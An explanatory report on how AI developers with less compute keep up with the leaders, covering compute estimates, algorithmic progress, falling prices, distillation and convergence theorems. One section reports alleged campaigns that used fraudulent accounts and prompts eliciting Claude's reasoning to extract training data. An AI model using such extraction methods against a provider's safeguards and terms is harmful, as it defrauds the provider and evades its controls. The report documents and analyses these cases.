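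The data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, because the compute these models use while answering could not be counted. With ten reasoning models added back, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it was still the largest factor. Developers have since put much more effort into reasoning and agents, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

### Big budgets that disappointed

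Among the richest developers, those with more money do not always have better AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
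| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet eleven months later its model led the public rankings. Anthropic's spending grew about fourfold a year during 2026, compared with threefold for OpenAI, so the gap in compute may have closed by then. Meta is a clearer case because it had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, but none of its models ranked in the top three.

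Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed models. Less than a year later, in April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models to a poor reception and postponed the largest, Behemoth. It then hired researchers at very high salaries for a new laboratory and reportedly discussed dropping Behemoth for a closed model. Meta did not run out of money between the two releases, so something else must have gone wrong, such as its choice of methods, its data or its management.

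Epoch AI also judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company, probably got less from their training compute than other leading models did. SpaceX, which now owns that company, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so these rivals can evidently put some of its chips to better use than it can.

All five developers have far more compute than MiniMax or Z.ai. A large budget seems nearly necessary to compete at the frontier, but skill and luck decide much of the ranking among developers that have one.

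### Why some inventions help large training runs more

A new method can help a rich developer far more than a poor one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models, removed one modern improvement at a time and measured how much extra compute the model needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together made training only 7.9 times as efficient, and including published estimates for improvements they had not tested still brought the total to less than 100 times.

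Most of the missing progress came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which almost all current language models use. An LSTM reads text in order and must compress what it has read into a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can access each earlier token directly. The Transformer therefore probably makes better use of extra weights and longer texts. In the experiments, it was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the typical training runs of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

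The other change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. With 1,000 times more compute, the older rule makes the model about 155 times larger but uses only 6.5 times more text, while the newer rule increases both about 32-fold. The two rules give nearly the same split for small runs but differ more as runs grow, so the correction saved large developers much more than small ones.

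Gundlach and colleagues conclude that frontier developers became tens of thousands of times more efficient. For a developer using only 10¹⁶ operations, better methods may have increased efficiency just 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware improvements did. Developers who run only small experiments can also overlook a valuable idea, because its advantage may not appear until someone pays for a large experiment.

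These numbers are long extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro has almost 100,000 times as many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were building ever larger ones. If compute had been scarce, they might have looked for different methods.

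The finding also matters less to today's rivals than it first appears, because MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek already have most of the benefit. They all use Transformers and train with far more than 10¹⁶ operations. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern Transformer's advantage over an early one hardly changed with size. Rich developers would gain an extra advantage from another change as large as the Transformer, but not from the ordinary improvements between such changes.

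### Can a poorer lab out-invent a rich one?

DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that made up for a lack of chips with better ideas. Its multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the record a model keeps of earlier text, so the model needs less memory to run. Its group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduces the computation needed for second-stage training. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and training rewards those that beat the group's average, whereas older methods needed a second large model to judge how good an answer should be. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many.

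Scarcity may encourage this kind of invention. A developer with few chips has to look for more efficient methods, and it loses less if a risky method ruins a training run. A rich developer with a billion-dollar run at stake has more reason to repeat what worked last time.

Epoch AI doubts that better methods are enough to close the gap. Testing a new method takes compute, and richer companies have more of it. They also have many of the best researchers. Modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with size, and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning alone was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in first-stage training compute. Good ideas from poorer developers also rarely stay exclusive to them. DeepSeek published its MLA and GRPO methods, so richer companies can use them too. If both sides become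 twice as efficient, a company with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

The historical part of this argument is weaker than the rest. Google's researchers trained the largest of the first Transformers in three and a half days on eight processors, which many universities could have afforded. Rich companies may have made the big discoveries because they employed the right people, and compute may have mattered mainly afterwards, for showing how much the ideas could achieve. In that case a poorer developer could still make the next big discovery, but it would have to profit from it before a richer company copied it.

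The "secret sauce" study gives little sign that DeepSeek was unusually efficient, despite the common belief that it had better methods than the leaders. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did. They estimate about 10 times as much for OpenAI and 60 times for Microsoft, which specialised in small models. The estimates for DeepSeek and OpenAI are too uncertain to rank the two, and R1 was not in the data.

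If ability depended only on a developer's own compute, the cheaper models would be much further behind than they are. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a rival with a tenth as much would reach the leader's current level after

ln(10) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.7 years

or about 20 months. Most estimates of the lag in general ability lie between six weeks and ten months. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside Moonshot AI and DeepSeek knows their full budgets, and followers may spend a larger share on final training runs. Still, they seem to make up at least half of the expected delay, and since there is little evidence that they invent better methods than the leaders, much of the help probably comes from the leaders' own work.

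## How do labs with less computing power keep up?

A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute can keep up only if it gets more out of each unit of compute than the leader does. Falling costs and borrowed ideas help both leaders and followers. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers more because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

### Falling costs

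*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price of a given level of AI ability is falling about 13-fold a year. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop.

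The price of AI at a given level of ability falls 75-fold a year when that level is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability until rivals arrive, so some of the early drop may come from shrinking profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. By Roodman and Bye's figures, cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall, because the price of computing has dropped far more slowly. Cheaper chips also help Chinese developers less than American ones, because the US restricts sales of the newest processors to China.

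At 13-fold a year, a tenfold drop takes

ln(10) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 0.9 years

or about 11 months. That is close to the longer estimates of how far the cheap models lag, but the match is partly a coincidence, because these are prices for running a model and a follower must also train one. The leaders' costs fall too. Both models in the GPQA example came from OpenAI, and Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models threaten the leaders less than people think for this reason. Falling costs bring any fixed level of ability within a poorer lab's budget sooner or later, but they leave the ratio between the two budgets as it was.

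### Copying ideas

Developers learn from rivals' papers and from the people they hire. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because a lab can then commit money to it with less fear of failure. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did.

The best-documented case comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Working from only an outline of its design, a small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months and published it on the same day as DeepMind's full account. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's estimate it used about half the computing power. Closing the remaining gap of about ten points depended on details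 that DeepMind had not yet published.

Reasoning models spread in a similar way. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview, but within months several labs had their own reasoning models, some trained with several times less compute. However, the fastest lab to copy the method may have been a well-funded one, Anthropic. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced it about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

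Designs spread even faster when models are openly released. In November 2023 a model from 01.AI, a Chinese company eight months old, reached the top of a ranking of open models. The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist* reported that the model used technology from Meta's LLaMA. 01.AI's founder, Lee Kai-Fu, replied that most AI companies did the same, and that 01.AI had trained the model from scratch on its own data.

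None of this gives poorer labs much of an advantage, because rich labs also copy published methods and researchers move in both directions. Labs that copy still need to run experiments, since MiniMax and Z.ai use more than three-quarters of their research compute on something other than final training runs. Even a lab that fully understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

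Labs that follow the leader spend less on dead ends, because the leader has already explored them. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast by two specialists in open-weight models, Nathan Lambert says an engineer on Moonshot AI's Kimi models told him it helps to be catching up instead of pushing the frontier. Lambert now thinks Chinese labs get more from each dollar, though he isn't sure why. Lower pay could be part of the reason. Chinese labs also have far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic, so they can use a larger share of their chips for research.

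### How distillation works

In its original form, distillation needs full access to the stronger model, known as the teacher. The developer runs the teacher and a weaker student on the same text and trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The loss at each step is

loss = −Σ p(teacher) × ln p(student)

summed over every possible next token. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 90% and "Sydney" 6%, the student learns both numbers.

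A rival usually sees only the teacher's text. It therefore treats each token in that text as certain and every other token as impossible, so distillation becomes ordinary training on unusually good text. The rival collects thousands of questions, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. Answers that include the teacher's intermediate reasoning are the most useful, because the student can learn how to work through a problem.

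This takes surprisingly little text. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. At the $40 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for the output of Claude Fable 5.2, that much text would cost

4,000 × $40 = $160,000

The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI reports their scores on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition mathematics problems, and on GPQA.

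| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. It does nearly as much calculation per token as R1 but needs only about a twentieth of the memory, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total. The smallest student solved most of the MATH problems but scored almost two-thirds lower than R1 on AIME. On GPQA, which has four-choice questions, it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. A tiny model can learn to work through standard problems, but it has too few weights to hold the knowledge that GPQA requires.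 Epoch AI would be surprised if a student could keep its teacher's full range of abilities at a hundredth of the size.

The compute saved also depends on how broad the copy's abilities have to be. Epoch AI estimates that distillation from R1 improved results on GPQA as much as using several times the first-stage training compute would have, and on MATH as much as using at least a hundred times the compute. There is less evidence on broad ability. Olmo 3, an American open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which Epoch AI treats as a distilled version of GPT-5, does well in direct comparisons, where people preferred the full model only 56% of the time, but it does worse on questions that need a lot of knowledge.

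Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation saves several times the compute across a broad range of tasks, but probably not ten times. If it reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of three to five, a tenfold gap shrinks to between two- and 3.3-fold. With the leader's compute growing fourfold a year, the follower would trail by about six to ten months instead of 20. That agrees with the longer measurements of the lag, so distillation could explain most of the delay that followers avoid. Followers could also avoid some of it because their failures use less compute and a larger share of their compute goes to final training runs.

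### The accusations against Chinese labs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists the number of exchanges (a question and its answer) for each company.

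| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |

In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce step-by-step examples for training a student model. Anthropic said it had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and that other account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China.

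In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot AI had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reported that some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that other researchers pointed to a lack of evidence.

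Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. K3's training text therefore probably included answers written by Claude, but the finding can't show how they got there or how much K3 learned from them.

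In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They say that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that Moonshot AI trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) adds that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year.

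The agencies were careless about at least one detail. They list Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Epoch AI dates Grok 4 to July 2025, six months after R1's release. Data from Grok 4 can only have gone into later versions.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges groundless. It described distillation as common practice and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot AI declined to comment on the agencies' charges, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

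### How much of the catch-up comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reports both views and Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The review leaves little doubt that the practice is widespread. In one published case from 2024, researchers in Shanghai chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model.

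Lambert and Brand think distillation helps less than it used to, because developers now put more of their effort into reinforcement learning, the part of second-stage training in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Teacher-written examples are most useful early in that stage, when the student learns what a good answer looks like.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues the reverse, that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable because a strong model can grade the student's attempts. Lambert objects that a large run involves tens of millions of attempts, and that using Fable or GPT-5.6 to grade them all would be slow and extremely expensive. Anthropic's figures partly support both. Some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a grader, as Thompson's argument would predict. But all 150,000 of DeepSeek's exchanges would cover less than 1% of a run with 20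 million attempts, and Moonshot AI's 3.4 million would cover 17%.

Lambert also points out that researchers who compared teacher models did not find that the strongest one produced the best students. If distillation were enough, any company could match K3 by training on its answers, but few have come close. The accusers and the sceptics can both be right. Chinese labs very probably trained on American models' answers on a large scale, but they also needed skill and a lot of their own compute to turn those answers into a good model.

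### DeepSeek-R1

All these mechanisms helped DeepSeek produce R1. OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible, but it kept o1's method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek worked out its own method, which started with V3, an ordinary language model, and used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. In a trial version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the worked examples that usually come first, and the model still learned to reason at length. DeepSeek then published the method and the weights, so other labs could study both.

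By Epoch AI's rough estimate, R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute. The public, however, heard mostly about a much more dramatic number, $5.6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3 and covers only the computing for V3's final training, at a rental price of about $2 for an hour of one processor's time. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1, as well as experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips. If final training runs made up 10% to 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as they did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total for compute alone would be

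$5.6 million ÷ 0.23 ≈ $24 million

at the low end and $56 million at the high end.

The American agencies call the $5.6 million misleading because it also omits the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. DeepSeek would probably have paid little for such data, though, since even 4 billion tokens would cost well under $1 million at today's highest list prices. OpenAI and others spent far more to build the teacher models, and a follower never has to pay that cost.

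R1 was therefore cheap relative to o1, but not as cheap as the headlines suggested. DeepSeek also made a real contribution of its own. Distillation can't explain R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning, because the model was learning from its own attempts.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's K3, announced on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, about four times as many as R1. Like R1, it is a mixture of experts, a design that divides much of the model into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 uses 16 of its 896 blocks and 104 billion of its weights for each token. Training it therefore takes 2.8 times as many operations per token as training R1 did.

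Moonshot AI did not sell K3 as a bargain either. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts K3's price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens with R1's role as a discount substitute. Within days of the launch, Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new users because it lacked the compute to serve them.

Kratsios alleged that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 processors and used similar hardware in Thailand. Lambert and Brand believe that Chinese labs have much more compute than they had for their previous models, partly through smuggling and through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Domestic chips are contributing too. Lambert and Brand think it very likely that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese processors, as it claims.

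K3 makes it harder to attribute the catch-up to efficiency. If a follower reaches the leader's earlier level by building a model four times larger, some of its progress comes from scale, as the leader's does. Nobody outside Moonshot AI knows how much K3 cost, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its improvement came from compute, from Claude's answers or from the company's own methods.

### Why copying does not carry a lab past the leader

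A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns from problems that the teacher can solve. If no Claude model can prove a certain theorem, Claude's answers contain no proof for a rival lab to copy. A student can do somewhat better than its teacher if it is trained only on the correct answers, or if it learns coding from one model and mathematics from another. Moonshot AI allegedly drew on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A student with several teachers might beat each of them on average, but it could not copy an ability that none of them had.

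Copying also takes time, during which leaders keep improving their models. While MiniMax was still collecting answers from Claude, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train on the answers before it had anything to release. Leaders can also keep their best models private, which leaves followers with older models to copy. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

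The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, goes further and says that because Chinese companies distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). That would be true of a company that only distilled, but a lab can use the compute it saves by distilling for reinforcement learning and its own ideas. It also needs a much smaller breakthrough to pass a leader three months ahead than one two years ahead.

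## Will the gap between rich and poor developers close in the long run?

Distillation and borrowed ideas keep followers close to the leader, but the gap could still shrink or grow as everyone's technology improves. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that it will shrink, even if one developer never spends more than $1,000 on training a model and the leader's budget more than triples every year. A 2026 sequel from the same group at MIT found that the argument holds for only some measures of ability.

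### The $1,000 developer

The argument starts from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its training compute. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Gundlach and colleagues use a law based on DeepMind's 2022 experiments:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute in FLOP. No model can get the loss below 1.7, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the loss is avoidable, but it falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times as much compute removes 30% of the avoidable loss, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much.

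Better chips multiply everyone's effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The leader also spends 3.57 times as much each year. Effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year for the $1,000 developer and 14-fold for the leader. Both start with $1,000, which buys about 10²⁰ operations and was enough for a leading model in 2017. After t years, the gap is

gap = 1070 × [(3.92^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155) − (14^t × 10²⁰)^(−0.155)]

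| Year | Leader's budget | Avoidable loss, $1,000 developer | Avoidable loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The leader pulls ahead at first because its extra money removes a lot of avoidable loss. By year 5 it has removed 87% of its initial avoidable loss, so further spending can remove little more. The $1,000 developer still has plenty of avoidable loss, and shared improvements in chips and algorithms remove 19% of it each year. After year 3.3, the $1,000 developer's loss falls by more each year than the leader's, so the gap narrows.

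The timing of the peak depends on the growth rates and the exponent, but not on the starting budget. An older scaling law with an exponent of 0.057 moves the peak to nine or ten years.

A gap of 0.09 is small but easy to detect. The leader's model typically gives the correct next token a 9% higher probability, compared with 22% at the peak. Gundlach and colleagues' formula implies that an ideal observer would need about 13 tokens of human text at the peak, and about 30 in year ten, to tell with a 5% chance of error which model predicts the text better.

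The gap closes much faster for people who only want to run models. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a fixed budget can run a model nine times larger each year. Training compute should grow with the square of a model's size, so the larger model would take about 81 times as much compute to train, far more than the leader's 14-fold growth. The user can therefore soon afford to run the best model. But this assumes that somebody has trained that model and lets others use it at cost, so the result applies more to customers than to rival developers.

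### What the data showed

Gundlach and colleagues checked both versions against scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of academic knowledge used in the "secret sauce" study. The best model priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens was rapidly catching up with the best model at any price. This fits the prediction about running costs. But scores can't exceed 100%, so they would eventually converge anyway as models improved, and competition also lowers prices.

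The check on training budgets was inconclusive. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Gundlach and colleagues used the number of weights as a rough substitute. The gap between small models and the best ones seemed to be constant or growing. For models with seven billion weights, their equations predict that the gap will peak around 2027, so a growing gap in 2025 is consistent with the equations but only weak evidence for them, especially because distillation has made the number of weights a poor guide to the compute behind a model.

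### Which measures converge

The sequel, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), extends the analysis to performance measures other than loss. It covers any measure that changes smoothly with compute and never gets worse as compute increases. The paper compares two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. A measure is "meek" if the gap between their scores always shrinks to zero, whatever the two growth rates, and "mighty" otherwise.

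On any bounded measure, the gap between rich and poor developers shrinks towards zero in the long run. Both developers' compute grows without limit, so both scores climb towards the same ceiling, though the slower developer takes longer to approach it.

An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. In symbols, for a measure P(C), the condition is

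P(C) ÷ ln(ln C) → 0 as C → ∞

The theorem also requires that the measure's rate of growth relative to log log C does not keep rising and falling forever.

The reason for this dividing line can be seen by taking logarithms of the two developers' compute. With growth of 14-fold and 3.92-fold a year, and ignoring the starting budget, the logarithms are 2.64t and 1.37t, which move further apart every year. Taking logarithms again gives ln(t) + ln(2.64) and ln(t) + ln(1.37). The difference is now constant:

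ln(2.64 ÷ 1.37) ≈ 0.66

If a measure grows like log log C, the gap between rich and poor developers eventually becomes constant. The gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than that.

Hardly any useful measure grows as slowly as ln(ln C), where C is compute. Increasing compute a millionfold, from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ operations, raises ln(ln C) only from 3.83 to 4.09. Fogelson and colleagues cite research in which a general ability score, calculated from many benchmarks, rises roughly in line with log C. On a score like that, the gap would keep widening for as long as the leader's compute grew at a faster rate than its rivals'.

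A third theorem shows that the same measures are still meek if compute grows as a power of time, such as t² or t³, instead of exponentially. The classification therefore doesn't require companies to keep multiplying their budgets, although slower growth delays convergence.

### A phone that can beat the world champion

Chess computers used to need expensive hardware to challenge the best humans, but any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A much more powerful computer has almost no advantage over the phone against humans, because the phone already wins nearly every game, though a stronger chess program can still beat the phone.

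One common way to rate players works like a lottery. Each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength, and their chance of winning a game is their share of both players' tickets. Suppose the champion has one ticket, the phone 100 and a large server 1,000. Ignoring draws, the phone beats the champion 99.0% of the time and the server does so 99.9% of the time. The server wins 91% of its games against the phone.

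A program can't win more than 100% of its games against humans, so the win rates of rich and poor developers' programs converge. Playing strength may have no upper limit, and studies of several board games found that it grows as a power of training compute. In some games the richer developer's advantage may still disappear, because two programs that play almost perfectly have little left to improve. In chess, two such programs can draw every game.

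### One success rate, three readings

The same results can show a gap closing or widening. Suppose an AI agent has to get every step of a task right, and each step has the same chance of an error. The longest task it can finish half the time is then

steps = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − error rate)

The table compares a cheap model with the leader at two dates, using invented error rates.

| | Cheap model, early | Leader, early | Cheap model, later | Leader, later |
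|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps correct | 99% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.999% |
| Errors per 100,000 steps | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Task finished half the time | 69 steps | 693 steps | 693 steps | 69,314 steps |

The gap in the percentage of correct steps shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.1, but the leader goes from making a tenth as many errors as the cheap model to making a hundredth as many. The tasks the leader can finish go from being ten times longer than those the cheap model can finish to a hundred times longer.

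Whether the gap matters in the long run depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct each time. For this engineer, cheap and expensive models will eventually work almost equally well. The other wants to give the agent the longest possible job, and will keep benefiting from better models.

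The formula is too strict for agents that notice and correct their own mistakes. Even so, the length of tasks that leading models can complete has grown exponentially, as the formula predicts if error rates keep falling by a constant proportion. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimates rose from about 30 seconds of human work for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

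### Contests that reward only the best

The theorems do not cover positional contests, because the reward depends on how a developer's ability compares with its rival's. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to the model with the best score. Even on a bounded measure, the leader stays slightly ahead at every date, so it could win every contract while its advantage shrinks towards nothing.

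Luck makes this less certain. Suppose the leader gets 99.9% of questions right on average and its rival 99.8%. On a test of 1,000 questions, the leader will score higher about 61% of the time, tie 21% and lose 18%. A buyer would need a much longer or harder test to identify the better model reliably. Luck helps the rival much less in high-speed trading, where the same contest is repeated constantly.

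### Who reaches new abilities first

The leader also gets each new ability first. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why falling costs need not change this. They distinguish two effects, taken from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), a paper about needing less training data.

The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper. In 2017, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, which many more people could afford. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. A developer with $1,000 in 2021 had 200 times the budget needed to match the 2017 result.

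Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. A model gains a certain ability once it passes a given level of performance. As training becomes more efficient, the large company gets the ability first, then the smaller company and finally the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large company's models perform well above that level.

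The MIT equations give the same order, and they show how long the $1,000 developer has to wait. It reaches any given loss after

ln(14) ÷ ln(3.92) ≈ 1.93

times as many years as the leader took. It matches the leader's year-2 model in year 3.9, a lag of 1.9 years, and the leader's year-5 model in year 9.7, a lag of 4.7 years. The gap in loss shrinks after year 3.3, but the lag keeps growing. A claim that cheap models are catching up can therefore be true in points of loss and false in months.

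The main rivals of today's leaders have growing budgets, which helps explain why they are months behind. If a follower's spending grows as fast as the leader's, under these equations its lag stays constant while the gap in loss shrinks.

Pilz and colleagues expect followers to catch up fully where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and further spending brings almost no benefit. Pilz and colleagues add that diminishing returns can have much the same effect as a ceiling. Gundlach and colleagues say that returns to compute diminish fast enough to have this effect across general-purpose AI. The two papers disagree more about how soon extra performance stops being useful than about the mathematics.

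### Do followers share the leader's progress?

The $1,000 developer depends entirely on progress made by others. If it got cheaper chips but not better algorithms, its effective compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.92-fold. The gap in loss would peak at 0.55 near year 6, still be 0.49 in year 10, and take about 43 years to fall to 0.09. Fogelson and colleagues point out that bounded measures eventually converge as long as some shared progress continues, but a delay of decades would make the theorem irrelevant to most decisions.

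AI developers share some of their technical advances but not all. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but published almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that such advances now spread largely when employees change companies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld what was driving its faster progress, partly to avoid showing others how to achieve it.

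Even so, enough progress spreads to narrow the gap considerably. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers' lag of six to seven months would roughly double, to 13 or 14 months, if they could not follow American developers.

### Does text prediction measure the right thing?

In the original paper, models converge in how well they predict a fixed body of human text, but a small improvement in prediction can go with a large change in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives losses for several of the company's models. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics.

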